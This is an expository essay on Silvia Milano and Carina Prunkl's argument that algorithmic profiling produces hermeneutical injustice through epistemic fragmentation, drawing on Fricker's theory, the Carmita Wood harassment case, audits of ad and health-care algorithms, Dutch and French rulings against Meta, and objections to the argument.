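# Silvia Milano and Carina Prunkl on algorithmic profiling as hermeneutical injustice

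## The article and the idea of hermeneutical injustice it builds on

In *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, Silvia Milano and Carina Prunkl argue that algorithmic profiling, the automated inference of information about a person from personal data, can leave people unable to recognise that a system is wronging them. People mostly arrive at the concepts for naming a wrong by comparing experiences, but profiling gives each person a separate experience that the others cannot see. On their account, this results in hermeneutical injustice, in which a person cannot make sense of an important part of their experience because shared concepts are missing or out of reach.

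Silvia Milano and Carina Prunkl are philosophers who work on the ethics of artificial intelligence. When the article came out, Milano taught at the University of Exeter and Prunkl was Assistant Professor for Ethics of Technology at Utrecht University. Milano is now an Akademische Rätin, a kind of lecturer, at the Technical University of Munich. Prunkl has moved to Inria, the French national research institute for computer science, and was one of two lead writers of the International AI Safety Report (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026).

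Milano and Prunkl submitted *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* to *Philosophical Studies* in July 2022. The journal accepted it in December 2023, published it online in February 2024 and printed it in volume 182(1) in 2025. Its examples (social media feeds, targeted job adverts and hospital risk scores) reflect the years in which Milano and Prunkl wrote it.

### Fricker's idea and the case of Carmita Wood

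In a 2007 book, the philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" for a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower. In testimonial injustice, one of the two forms she identified, a hearer gives a speaker less credit than the speaker deserves because of a prejudice about the speaker's sex, race or religion. *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice* (Fricker 2017) takes an example from the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Ripley has killed Dickie Greenleaf, and she has the words to express her suspicion, but Dickie's father dismisses her as a hysterical, lovelorn woman.

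In hermeneutical injustice, the speaker, the hearer or both lack a concept that fits what happened, so the hearer may listen sincerely and still not understand. Fricker insists that nobody commits testimonial or hermeneutical injustice on purpose, and that hermeneutical injustice has a structural cause that individual goodwill cannot remove. The idea can therefore apply to a company that does not intend to confuse the people it profiles.

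Feminists of colour, including Patricia Hill Collins, had described hermeneutical injustice before Fricker named it, as Milano and Prunkl acknowledge. In *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*, an Oxford thesis on hermeneutical injustice, Clanchy (2023) goes back to 1892, when Anna Julia Cooper blamed inaccurate accounts of Black women's situation on white men's dominance of intellectual life.

Fricker's main example comes from Cornell University in the 1970s, and Clanchy retells it in detail from histories of the period. Carmita Wood, a Black single mother, took a job in a nuclear physics laboratory there in 1966. Five years later she became the first woman to work as an administrative assistant. The promotion brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor who would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers, or stand where she could see him and suggestively jiggle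 his hand in his pocket. Under the stress she developed chronic arm pain that several doctors could not relieve. She asked for a transfer, did not get one, and resigned in 1974. When she applied for unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had left, and she could say only that her reasons were personal. The state turned down her claim and then her appeal.

Cornell's Human Affairs Program had hired Lin Farley, a former Associated Press reporter, to teach a course on women and work. According to the historian Carrie Baker (2005), in *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement*, there was so little to read on the subject that in autumn 1974 Farley turned to consciousness-raising, the feminist practice of having women talk through their own experience together. Every woman in the class turned out to have left or lost at least one job because of how men there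 behaved. Then Wood came to Farley for help and told a similar story. Karen Sauvigné, who worked with Farley, recalled that none of them "had ever told anyone before".

Farley, Sauvigné and their colleague Susan Meyer decided to hold a speak-out, a meeting at which women would testify about such treatment, and they needed a name for the treatment to advertise the event. They considered "coercion" and "intimidation" before settling on "sexual harassment", as Erin Blakemore recounts for History.com. "We all needed to be talking about the same thing," Farley said later. The phrase appears in their press release of 3 April, *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation* (Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné 1975). In it, Wood says that pinching, leering and propositions are as intolerable at work as poor lighting or safety hazards. On 4 May, 275 women came to the speak-out and about twenty of them testified.

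Milano and Prunkl conclude from this that the concept came out of people comparing experiences, and that they could compare them because Farley's seminar gave them a place to do so. Their whole argument depends on this point. The historical record supports it, though it is more complicated than their short retelling. In their version the seminar discussions led to the term, whereas in Baker's account the three activists coined it some months later, after Wood's arrival and for a practical purpose.

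A more serious doubt is whether Wood was unable to understand her own experience until she spoke to Farley, as Milano and Prunkl hold, following Fricker. Several critics whom Clanchy cites find this hard to reconcile with Wood's decision to seek help from a feminist consciousness-raising group. Clanchy therefore bases the example on Wood's failure to make the official understand, which hardly anyone disputes. The case is good evidence that comparing experiences turns a private trouble into a recognised pattern that others can be made to see, but weaker evidence that a person on her own cannot tell that something is wrong.

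For Fricker, the lack of a concept is unjust only when it is due at least partly to hermeneutical marginalisation, a group's unequal share in producing the shared concepts and interpretations with which people understand experience. (Fricker calls these hermeneutical resources; Milano and Prunkl also call them epistemic resources.) A patient with a disease that no doctor has yet described also lacks the means to make sense of an important experience, but that may just be bad luck. Fricker argues that Wood had no name for what the professor did to her in significant part because women had too little say in which experiences got names. Fricker also requires the victim to belong to the marginalised group, a condition that Clanchy and others dispute.

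Marginalisation of this kind is an indirect form of discrimination, so in 2017 Fricker proposed calling both of her original forms of epistemic injustice "discriminatory". This distinguishes them from "distributive" epistemic injustice, in which someone gets less than a fair share of a good such as education or information. She wanted to keep the discriminatory category narrow and warned against stretching it to cover every unfair manipulation of who gets to know what. Anyone who extends it to a new technology has to address that warning.

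### Formation, uptake and application

The philosopher José Medina extended Fricker's account. In *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities* (2013), Medina objected that Fricker had treated hermeneutical injustice mainly as a matter of meaning and had paid too little attention to how people speak and respond to one another. Milano and Prunkl adopt a distinction between two varieties from Medina's 2017 handbook chapter. Semantically produced hermeneutical injustice occurs when there is no label for an experience, as in Wood's case. Performatively produced hermeneutical injustice occurs when listeners judge a person unintelligible because of how that person talks. Milano and Prunkl's example is the claim that women express ethical judgements in a style of their own, which others have sometimes dismissed as morally immature. A new word would have helped Wood, but it does little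 for someone whose way of speaking has already led listeners to dismiss them.

Milano and Prunkl fit both varieties into a simple model of how a concept comes into use. The model has three steps (formation, uptake and application), and a failure at any of them can lead to injustice.

Formation is the creation of the concept, often together with a name. At Cornell, this happened in the seminar and in the brainstorm before the speak-out. Formation fails when no concept exists or when a concept leaves out cases it should cover. Medina's semantic variety of hermeneutical injustice is a failure of formation.

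Uptake happens when a concept enters the stock that society shares. A group can have a good concept that the rest of society lacks, either because people in dominant positions refuse to acknowledge it or because they mishear those who offer it (Medina's performative variety). The Cornell story illustrates this step, though Milano and Prunkl do not follow it this far. By April 1975 Farley's group was using the term in print, while New York's unemployment service still classed Wood's reasons for leaving as "personal" and "non-compelling". Baker counts six federal district courts that issued opinions on such treatment between 1974 and 1976. Five of them held that it was not sex discrimination, reasoning that it was a personal and isolated problem. No federal appeals court ruled the other way until July 1977.

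Application means using the concept on one's own case, as the women at the speak-out did when they described incidents from their own jobs. Milano and Prunkl illustrate how it can fail with the Netflix series Sex Education, in which a man sexually assaults a character named Aimee on a bus. She and everyone around her know what sexual assault is, yet she does not see that it has happened to her until friends notice a change in her behaviour and ask about it. Milano and Prunkl report that such reactions are common among victims, possibly because recognising the assault threatens their sense of their own integrity. This step is the furthest from Fricker's original idea, since society has the concept and so, in a way, does Aimee. Milano and Prunkl include it because she still cannot apply the concept when she needs to.

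All three steps depend on what Milano and Prunkl call epistemic infrastructure, the institutions, spaces and channels through which people share and compare experience. It includes schools, universities, libraries and social networks. In the Cornell case, it consisted of a course, an office that Wood could walk into, a community centre, and the mailing lists of the American Civil Liberties Union, which Sauvigné used to ask women lawyers whether they had similar cases.

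A room and a mailing list may not be enough, though. Milano and Prunkl borrow the philosopher Charlie Crerar's notion of an "expressively free environment", in which people can discuss an experience in ways that help them understand it. The organisers of the speak-out evidently saw the same need, since they kept the press out so that women could talk as openly as possible.

Milano and Prunkl call the model highly idealised, and the Cornell events show why. The women there recognised their own experience in one another's stories before anyone had proposed a name, so they were partly applying the concept before it was fully formed. The argument depends less on the order of the steps than on their shared reliance on infrastructure. If people lose the places where they compare experience, all three steps can fail together. Milano and Prunkl present this as a different cause from the one in Wood's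 case, where the gap reflected a sexist distribution of power. They also grant that the internet has made it easier than ever for members of marginalised groups to contact one another, but they object to what profiling does to the experience those people would have to compare.

### Profiling, and two kinds of trouble with it

Machine-learning systems do most of the profiling that Milano and Prunkl discuss. Such a system builds a statistical model from training data, then uses it to predict what new people like, how they will perform or what medical care they need. A company can use these predictions to decide which posts, search results, products or news each user sees. Milano and Prunkl say they will confine themselves to this online personalisation, but some of their most telling examples come from hospitals, banks and hiring. A patient with a risk score is not looking at a personalised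 feed, so an argument about feeds may not apply to the patient unchanged.

Milano and Prunkl sort the epistemic risks of profiling into problems of inference and problems of enquiry. A problem of inference is a flaw in the profile or in what the system concludes from it. They cite a 2015 experiment in which Datta and colleagues found that setting the gender to "female" on Google's ad settings page led to fewer adverts for high-paying jobs. Poor data can produce such results, and so can a badly chosen proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one of interest. Their example of a bad proxy comes from an American health-care algorithm that made news in 2019. It used the cost of a patient's care over one year as a proxy for health. Black patients had less access to care and so used less of it, and the system gave them lower risk scores than equally ill white patients.

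Researchers on algorithmic fairness have studied at length the problems that arise when some groups are scarce or badly recorded in training data. Milano and Prunkl add that if people treat a predictive model as a resource for understanding the world, then those groups have had an unequal share in making that resource, which is a case of what Fricker calls hermeneutical marginalisation.

Problems of enquiry concern the person rather than the profile, in that profiling impairs someone's capacity to reason about their situation and understand it. Either kind of problem can occur without the other. An accurate profile may still leave its subject unable to understand their situation, while a biased profile that its subject can read and compare with other people's at least gives that person something to object to. Most of the article concerns enquiry.

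Milano and Prunkl give three reasons why people often cannot access or understand their own profiles. They may not know that anyone is profiling them. They may know, but face technical or institutional hurdles to obtaining the profile. Or they may obtain it but be unable to interpret it or the inferences that the system draws from it. The patients in the health-care case did not know that an algorithm was scoring them. Even if they had known, the hospital might have refused them access. If they had gained access, the model might have combined so many variables that even specialists could not say why it produced a given score.

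All three obstacles arise between one person and one system. They are forms of opacity, in which the people affected cannot see or understand how a system reaches its outputs. Symons and Alvarado had already connected opacity with epistemic injustice in 2022. Milano and Prunkl accept that connection but add another cause, which lies in the relations among the people a system profiles. They call it epistemic fragmentation, meaning that each person has little or no access to what the others are shown, or to the facts about those others needed to make a comparison.

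## How profiling is said to keep people from understanding their treatment

### Personal context and epistemic fragmentation

Milano and Prunkl call people epistemically fragmented when they have little or no access to one another's personal contexts. They define a personal context as information about a person (identity, beliefs, interests, characteristics) together with information about whatever else that person encounters in a given setting.

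Milano and Prunkl use a seminar room as an example of a setting without epistemic fragmentation. The participants differ in identity and state of mind, but they all hear the same talk and can see that the others hear it too. Someone who finds a remark offensive can look around to see how the others took it. A viewer who follows YouTube's recommendations, by contrast, watches alone. YouTube may recommend the same video to thousands of other people, but the viewer cannot tell who they are or what else the site has offered them. So people can be epistemically fragmented even when they all see the same thing, if none of them knows what the others see.

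The idea comes from a 2021 paper on advertising regulation by Milano, Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Christopher Russell, *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*. Advertising regulators have long relied on complaints, mostly from people who are not themselves at risk. A financial adviser might report an advert for a fraudulent tax scheme, or a teacher might report a fashion advert that plays on teenagers' worries about their bodies. This works in print because every reader of a newspaper sees the same adverts. Online, a system that targets the tax advert at people in financial difficulty may never show it to the adviser. Milano and colleagues also imagine a car advert that relies on a sexist stereotype and reaches only people who agree with the stereotype, so hardly anyone who sees it objects.

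Omissions are even harder to catch. People cannot complain about a job vacancy that never appeared on their screen, and someone can discover the omission only by comparing what different groups see.

Milano and colleagues distinguish fragmentation from the better-known "filter bubble", in which personalisation keeps a person away from information and opinions unlike their own. More varied content would fix a filter bubble but not fragmentation, because someone can see a wide variety of adverts and still not know what anyone else sees. Fragmentation also does not depend on polarisation, which helps the argument because later research found that filter bubbles may polarise people less than many had feared. Better privacy would not fix fragmentation either, since an advertising system that leaked no personal data could still hide each person's adverts from everyone else.

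The 2021 paper is mostly about bystanders and regulators, who can no longer speak up for people whose adverts they do not see. Milano and Prunkl make the bolder claim that the affected people themselves may lack the means to understand what is happening to them. This may be true of the teenager who sees a fashion advert that her teacher, who never sees it, has no evidence of. Milano and Prunkl grant that fragmentation is sometimes welcome, because anonymity lets people try out ideas without fear of the consequences.

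### The argument in four premises

Milano and Prunkl do not number their premises, but the argument runs as follows.

1. People form, take up and apply the concepts they need to understand their treatment by sharing and comparing experience.
2. Personalisation based on profiling hides people's personal contexts from one another.
3. Profiling therefore impairs the formation, uptake and application of those concepts.
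4. The impairment falls hardest on groups that are already at a disadvantage.

Milano and Prunkl conclude that profiling is a source of hermeneutical injustice. They call this kind "infrastructurally produced" because it comes from a defect in the channels through which people compare experiences.

The claim that profiling impairs all three steps follows only if people have no good substitute for seeing one another's contexts. They could ask a friend what is on her screen, but Milano and Prunkl answer that people rarely think to ask. A woman whose feed contains only low-paid vacancies could wonder whether everyone sees the same ones and why they all pay so badly, but more often she accepts the feed as it is. Farley's students at Cornell did not need to suspect a pattern in advance, because it came out as they talked about their jobs, but a personalised feed offers no such occasion to compare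 experiences.

The argument needs its fourth premise to establish an injustice rather than only a harm, because nobody with a personalised feed knows what other people see in theirs. A man who sees the well-paid vacancies doesn't know what women are shown, just as they don't know what he is shown. Milano and Prunkl reply that algorithmic discrimination mostly affects communities that already suffer from structural injustice, so hiding it harms them most. They add that in a society shaped by past injustice, we should expect a lack of shared spaces to lead to hermeneutical injustice. This expectation is reasonable, but they don't measure who understands less.

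### How each step can fail

Farley's students could find one another because they knew they were women, but profiling often sorts people into groups that nobody would recognise. In Milano and Prunkl's example, Facebook's news feed relies on fine-grained, machine-generated similarity categories that often match no familiar social group. Suppose a lender's system picks out people who browse late at night on old phones and offers them more expensive loans. The members of that group have no name for it, do not know they belong to it and cannot look for the others.

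Systems can also discriminate by association, which means treating someone badly because of a link to a protected group. A man whose reading habits resemble those of many women might miss the same job openings they do, and he would have little reason to suspect sex discrimination. Milano and Prunkl think people may discover such patterns only by luck, since the patterns are hard to imagine beforehand.

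This failure of formation is the most original part of the argument and the hardest to test. Milano and Prunkl concede that a missing concept is often clear only in retrospect, and they give no worked example of a wrong done by profiling that still lacks a name. They return instead to job adverts that differ by sex, but the concept of sex discrimination has existed for decades. They also use these adverts to illustrate a failure of formation in one place and a failure of uptake in another.

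Milano and Prunkl's main example of failed uptake is content moderation, the removal of harmful posts and adverts from social media. Automated tools scan the huge volume of material and block or flag what looks suspect, and human moderators then make quick final decisions, often in harsh conditions. Both use rigid categories that are meant to apply in every context. The users who suffer most from harmful content may understand better what is wrong with it, but they have no way to change the categories to reflect what they know. Milano and colleagues had made the related argument in 2021 that what a society counts as harmful changes as people become aware of new problems, so a platform or regulator that sets a fixed definition may hold back that change.

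Milano and Prunkl connect people's difficulty in understanding their treatment to an imbalance of power. A platform may know more about its users than they know about themselves. They quote the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's observation that people who challenge an algorithm's score are held to a much higher standard of evidence than the algorithm is.

Moderation shows a failure of uptake, but it is poor evidence that fragmentation causes that failure. Users would still have no say in the rules even if they could see one another's feeds in full. Moderation categories are also meant to apply to everyone, which is nearly the opposite of personalisation. The failure looks more like ordinary hermeneutical marginalisation, with the platform in the dominant position.

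Three examples concern application. The first is Aimee in *Sex Education*, who tries to brush off an assault until her friends learn of it by chance and help her talk about it. Milano and Prunkl say her experience then becomes less fragmented. If the assault had taken place on a screen that only she could see, her friends would have had less to notice.

In one example, a man called Adam is bullied in a community that gossips about victims and judges how they react. He knows what bullying is and would recognise it at once in a film, but a protective reflex stops him from recognising it in his own life, because admitting that he is a victim would expose him to the same scrutiny. Milano and Prunkl suggest that something similar may happen when profiling singles out a stigmatised trait. Adam is imaginary and his isolation has nothing to do with computers, so the example makes the mechanism plausible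 but doesn't show that profiling triggers it.

In the third example, which is real, a whistleblower revealed that Facebook had conducted internal research on Instagram and the mental health of young girls at risk of anxiety. Many girls know that the pictures they see on Instagram are posed and filtered, and schools often discuss the effect on self-image. Milano and Prunkl cite studies that nevertheless found increased anxiety. They conclude that the girls have the concepts but fail to apply them to themselves.

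This example supports the argument less well than Aimee's case, where the company of others made the difference. Milano and Prunkl themselves trace the failure to repeated exposure and to deeply rooted sexist norms about appearance, neither of which requires that girls be unable to see one another's feeds. A girl may also understand exactly how the pictures affect her and still feel inadequate, so her problem would not be a lack of understanding.

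### Two audits of the 2010s

Milano and Prunkl rely on two audits as evidence that profiling conceals unfair treatment. Both describe systems as they were years ago, but they show how the patterns were found.

*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2015) describes a May 2014 experiment with 1,000 simulated users of Google's advertising system. A program set the gender of half the users to female and half to male on Google's Ad Settings page. All the users then visited 100 leading employment websites and collected the adverts that Google placed on the *Times of India* site. A classifier trained on the adverts of 900 users predicted the gender of the remaining 100 with 93% accuracy. The strongest predictors of a male user were two adverts for a service that coached people for "$200k+" executive posts. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318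 times to the female group.

These adverts were for a single coaching service rather than for jobs. When Datta and colleagues repeated the experiment in July, the two adverts had almost vanished. Google showed one of them 48 times, always to male users, but that was too few for a statistically significant result. Datta and colleagues could not tell whether Google, the advertiser or some interaction between them had caused the difference, and they did not claim that it was typical.

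Another of their experiments comes closer to Adam's situation. Simulated users who had visited websites about substance abuse received adverts for a rehabilitation centre 3,309 times, about 16% of all the adverts they saw, while the control group received none. The Ad Settings page, where Google listed the interests it had inferred, showed no trace of the visits. A real person with this stigmatised problem would have found no hint on the page of why they were seeing the adverts.

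The second audit examined the health-care algorithm that used cost as a proxy for health. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, uses the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with the risk scores that a commercial algorithm gave them between 2013 and 2015. The hospital used the scores to find patients for a programme of extra care. It automatically identified those above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

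At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 White patients had. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated an algorithm without this gap by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the Black share of patients selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so by predicting cost the algorithm underestimated their need for care. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data, the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black with a model that predicted cost and 26.7% Black with one that predicted chronic conditions. The doctors who made the final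 decisions corrected only a small part of the bias.

Milano and Prunkl rightly stress that researchers, not the job-seekers or patients, found the pattern in both cases, but the two cases support their argument unequally. A group of men and women who compared screens in May 2014 might well have noticed a difference of nearly six to one. Patients would have had much less chance, because they would have needed the scores and diagnoses of many others, and medical records were confidential long before anyone profiled patients. Milano and Prunkl describe the discovery of the bias in the patients' case as the result of routine statistical checks, but Obermeyer and colleagues emphasise how rarely outsiders get to see an algorithm's inputs, predictions and outcomes together. Opacity and the number of cases needed to see the bias hid it from patients at least as much as personalisation did.

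### Job adverts on Facebook

Later audits have shown that the problem with job adverts persisted after the Google experiment. They mainly examine skewed delivery, in which a platform shows an advert disproportionately to some groups although the advertiser wanted a balanced audience. According to *Into the Unknown* (2026), which reviews this research, delivery algorithms have persistently skewed adverts for jobs, housing and education against historically subordinated groups. This skew can arise without anyone intending it. In one study the review describes, Lambrecht and Tucker found that adverts for careers in science and technology went mostly to men because advertisers compete harder for women's attention, which makes women more expensive to reach.

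To test Facebook, the campaign group Global Witness paid to advertise real vacancies from the job site Indeed, using neutral wording and pictures. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, described the results in October 2026 in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. After about a week, Facebook had shown jobs for electricians and mechanics mainly to men, and jobs for teachers and hairdressers mainly to women. Dotto (2025) reported in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that Global Witness found such patterns in the Netherlands and five other countries.

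Bureau Clara Wichmann took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which decided on 18 February 2025 that Meta, Facebook's owner, had discriminated on grounds of sex. The institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm. The adverts had also reached some age groups more than others, but the institute did not find age discrimination. Bannor said Meta acknowledged at the hearing that the algorithm uses age, interests, location and gender to decide who sees which advert. Meta also maintained that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

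France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar finding of indirect sex discrimination on 10 October 2025. It gave Meta three months to report how it would make job adverts non-discriminatory. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

As in the earlier audits, outsiders found the pattern, and they had to buy adverts to do it. This supports the claim that a personalised feed hides discrimination from the people who see it. The rulings give less support to the claim about concepts, because once Global Witness had the figures, two equality bodies applied the existing law on indirect discrimination without needing a new idea. Women in the Netherlands who use Facebook can now learn from the decision that the site's algorithm sorted vacancies by sex, but not which vacancies they missed.

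## Whether this is hermeneutical injustice: objections and replies

Nobody appears to have published a paper devoted to rebutting Milano and Prunkl. The objections come from philosophers writing about epistemic injustice more generally, and from tensions among the article's own examples. A critic could accept that profiling hides unfair treatment and still deny that the result is hermeneutical injustice, or that fragmentation causes it.

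### Can a loss that everyone suffers be unjust?

Fricker counts the lack of a concept as unjust only when it results from hermeneutical marginalisation, but fragmentation affects everyone who uses a personalised service. Milano and Prunkl answer that it harms disadvantaged groups most. This changes the test from what caused the gap in shared concepts to whom the gap hurts. A gap can hurt disadvantaged groups most even if their marginalisation didn't cause it.

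They could give a better answer by using Fricker's account of how concepts spread. According to Clanchy's *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?* (2023), Fricker thinks the most obvious places where this happens are professions such as journalism, politics, academia and law. A group with few members in those professions has to rely more on ordinary conversation, as Farley's students did. If profiling makes it harder for everyone to compare experiences informally, such a group loses its main way of forming concepts, while other groups still have newspapers and courts. Profiling would then deepen hermeneutical marginalisation, and the resulting gaps would have the kind of cause Fricker requires. This answer needs evidence that disadvantaged groups do depend more on informal comparison, and Milano and Prunkl don't supply any.

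Clanchy argues that one of Fricker's own examples, from Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, does not meet her other condition, that the victim must belong to the marginalised group. Jed Parry stalks Joe, a journalist, under the delusion that Joe loves him, and wants to convert him to Christianity. Joe phones the police and says that Parry is harassing him. The officer asks whether Parry has hurt, threatened or tried to blackmail him. Joe says no each time, and the officer tells him that trying to convert someone is not against the law. Parry later tries to have Joe killed.

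Fricker calls this a hermeneutical injustice, but Joe is a white, educated, straight man who works in one of the professions that shape concepts. She suggests that the officer marginalises Joe by trivialising his complaint. Clanchy replies that the officer does so only after Joe has failed to make himself understood, and looks for an explanation in the history of the word "stalking". In 1976 the *Washington Post* used it for a serial killer's habit of following women, and film reviewers then applied it to horror-film villains. California passed the first American law against stalking in 1990, after a fan murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer. Men dominated the newspapers, the film industry and the legislature, although most victims of stalking are women. The concept they produced did not easily fit a man who was not famous and whose stalker had not yet threatened him. On Clanchy's account,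 Joe suffers "collateral damage" from the marginalisation of women.

Clanchy's change would help Milano and Prunkl with discrimination by association. A man who misses job openings because his reading habits resemble those of many women is in much the same position as Joe. He would not meet Fricker's condition, but Clanchy's account can include him.

Clanchy still requires that some group's marginalisation explain the gap. Otherwise, Clanchy says, we would think Joe had been harmed but not wronged in this way. The borrowers who browse late at night on old phones might meet this requirement if old phones are a sign of poverty and poor people have had little say in which lending practices get names. But suppose the lender's system picked people out by a trait unrelated to social disadvantage, such as their choice of web browser. Those people could fairly complain about the price of their loans,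 but neither Fricker nor Clanchy would call their confusion a hermeneutical injustice. So the unfamiliar groups that make Milano and Prunkl's argument original are also the hardest to count as victims of hermeneutical injustice.

### Missing facts and missing concepts

A woman who isn't shown well-paid vacancies on Facebook seems to need information rather than a concept. She has the concept of sex discrimination but does not know that anything has happened to her. Carmita Wood was in the opposite position, because she knew what the professor had done but had no name for it.

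Milano and Prunkl also count it as hermeneutical injustice when someone has a concept but fails to apply it, as with Aimee in *Sex Education*. But Aimee knew what the man on the bus did. Another fact would not have helped her, and she came to understand the assault by talking to friends. The job-seeker would probably understand her situation as soon as someone showed her the figures, as the Dutch and French equality bodies did. Both women fail to apply a concept, but only Aimee has trouble interpreting her experience.

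Fricker already has another category for the job-seeker's problem, distributive epistemic injustice, which she distinguishes from hermeneutical injustice in *Replies to Alcoff, Goldberg and Hookway on Epistemic Injustice*. *Speak No Evil*, which proposes necessary and sufficient conditions for hermeneutical injustice, warns that without clear hallmarks, people may include cases that have only some of them. The job-seeker's case looks like one of these.

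Hopster (2024) gives Milano and Prunkl some support, arguing in *Socially disruptive technologies and epistemic injustice* that hermeneutical marginalisation can arise from overlaps and misalignments between concepts as well as from gaps. This fits Joe's case, since the word "stalking" existed but would have misled the officer. Borrowing from the philosopher Rachel Fraser, Clanchy says a concept fits badly when listeners draw the wrong conclusions from it or fail to draw the right ones.

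"Discrimination" could fit badly in the same way. Suppose people assume that discrimination must be intentional. A woman might then learn that Facebook showed her fewer adverts for technical jobs because advertisers pay more to reach women, and conclude that nobody had discriminated against her. She would misunderstand her treatment even though she had both the fact and the word. But overlaps and misalignments are faults in concepts, so Hopster's argument does not cover a woman who understands indirect discrimination but has never seen the figures.

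Milano and Prunkl can reply that facts and concepts are hard to separate while a concept is still forming. The women in Farley's class learned from one another that other women had left jobs for the same reason, and the concept grew out of that information. If profiling hides such a pattern for long enough, a lack of information can turn into a lack of concepts. This is a good reply for wrongs that nobody has named yet, but it is much weaker for sex discrimination in job adverts, the example they rely on most.

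The job-seeker may not care which kind of injustice it is, since she has lost a chance at a job. Clanchy (2026) discusses a similar worry from David Ludwig, that philosophers with limited attention may sideline material justice by concentrating on epistemic justice. For Milano and Prunkl, the classification matters because it affects the remedy. Publishing the figures would be enough if Aimee lacked only a fact, but she needed people to talk to.

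### Opacity, norms and trust in machines

Even if the injury is hermeneutical, something other than fragmentation, such as opacity, may cause it. Symons and Alvarado stress opacity in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Tech* (2022), where they argue that data science can give administrators and companies unjust power over people and make errors hard to find and correct. Most real systems are both opaque and fragmented, so the two causes are easier to tell apart in imagined cases.

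If the hospital in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues had fully explained its risk score to every patient, a Black patient could have read that the score predicted the cost of her care, seen which entries in her records raised or lowered it, and checked that race was not among them. She might even have agreed that the prediction was accurate. She still could not have known from her own file that white patients with the same score were healthier. The system would have been transparent, and only the lack of comparison with other patients would have kept her from seeing the bias.

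The reverse case could arise with the automated opioid risk scores that Pozzi discusses in *Automated opioid risk scores* as a source of hermeneutical injustice in health care. Suppose the members of a chronic pain support group all receive scores that neither they nor their doctors can explain. They compare scores and find that everyone who has changed doctors several times has a high one. They could now name this pattern and complain about it. But they can't tell whether changing doctors raised the scores or whether something else caused both, so opacity still limits what they understand.

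Fragmentation can therefore cause harm by itself, and removing it would leave some of the harm from opacity. In the hospital, though, the fragmentation came from medical confidentiality, not profiling.

In the Instagram example, the girls would have met the same sexist norms about appearance if they had all read one printed magazine. Fragmentation might make it harder for them to resist those norms together, but it would then be a secondary cause.

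Trust in machines could be another cause. *Technological bias, illusory impartiality, and the injustice of hermeneutical obstruction* (Whitaker 2024) describes a common assumption that algorithms are neutral because no human makes the choice in each case. Someone who believes this has little reason to ask what other people see, which might explain why people so rarely compare their feeds, as Milano and Prunkl observe. But the two causes could also reinforce each other, since seeing a friend's very different list of vacancies is one of the likelier ways to start doubting that an algorithm is neutral.

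In *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, Miragoli traces the structural roots of AI-based injustice to conformism. Conformism is almost the opposite of fragmentation, and it fits content moderation better. Neither diagnosis needs to cover every case, since a platform can give each user a different feed and still judge all their posts by the same rules.

### People who compare notes anyway

Social media users do compare their experiences, and they coin words for what they find. "Shadowbanning", for example, means that a platform quietly reduces how many people see someone's posts. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, cite research on such experiences. Delmonaco and colleagues (2024) studied how marginalised users "perceive, theorize, and 'prove'" shadowbanning, and Carolina Are (2022) studied her own experience of being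 censored on Instagram as a pole dancer.

Users of personalised platforms developed a concept for something the platforms did to them, and they did so largely online. This is awkward for the claim that profiling impairs the formation of concepts. Milano and Prunkl grant that the internet helps people share experiences, but they need to explain why sharing leads to new concepts in some cases and not in others.

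One explanation is that victims of shadowbanning can notice its effects. Someone whose posts usually reach thousands of people notices when they reach dozens, and can ask others whether the same has happened to them. But a woman who is never shown an advert for a well-paid job sees no sign that anything is missing. If this is right, fragmentation matters most for omissions and for small differences that look normal to each person, and Milano and Prunkl should narrow their claim accordingly.

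Users may also have to compare their experiences on the very platform they suspect. A user who complains on Instagram about shadowbanning there depends on Instagram to show people the complaint. Users can still move to another site or meet in person, but the platform partly controls how easily they can reach each other online.

Coining a word is also only the first of Milano and Prunkl's three steps. Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, uses "hermeneutical dissent" for cases in which marginalised groups have produced their own tools for interpreting their experience. Critics had complained that Fricker's account ignored such groups or left no room for them. A pole dancer may understand what has happened to her account and still fail to convince the platform. That would be a failure of uptake, and seeing other people's feeds would fix it only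 if she had failed for lack of evidence.

### Concepts as goods to be delivered

Most work that cites Milano and Prunkl uses their ideas. In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024), Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed survey earlier research on algorithms and epistemic injustice, including studies of child welfare systems and of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They single out Milano and Prunkl for extending analyses that had focused on individuals to include the relationships through which people pass on collective knowledge.

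Other researchers have tried to turn hermeneutical injustice into a quantity. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi treat each form of epistemic injustice as a gap between an ideal condition and the actual one. For hermeneutical injustice, in slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

deficit = |i_c − i_a|

Here i_c stands for the shared interpretative resources and i_a for the part that person *a* can access. If the shared resources included ten relevant concepts and *a* could use only seven, the deficit would be three.

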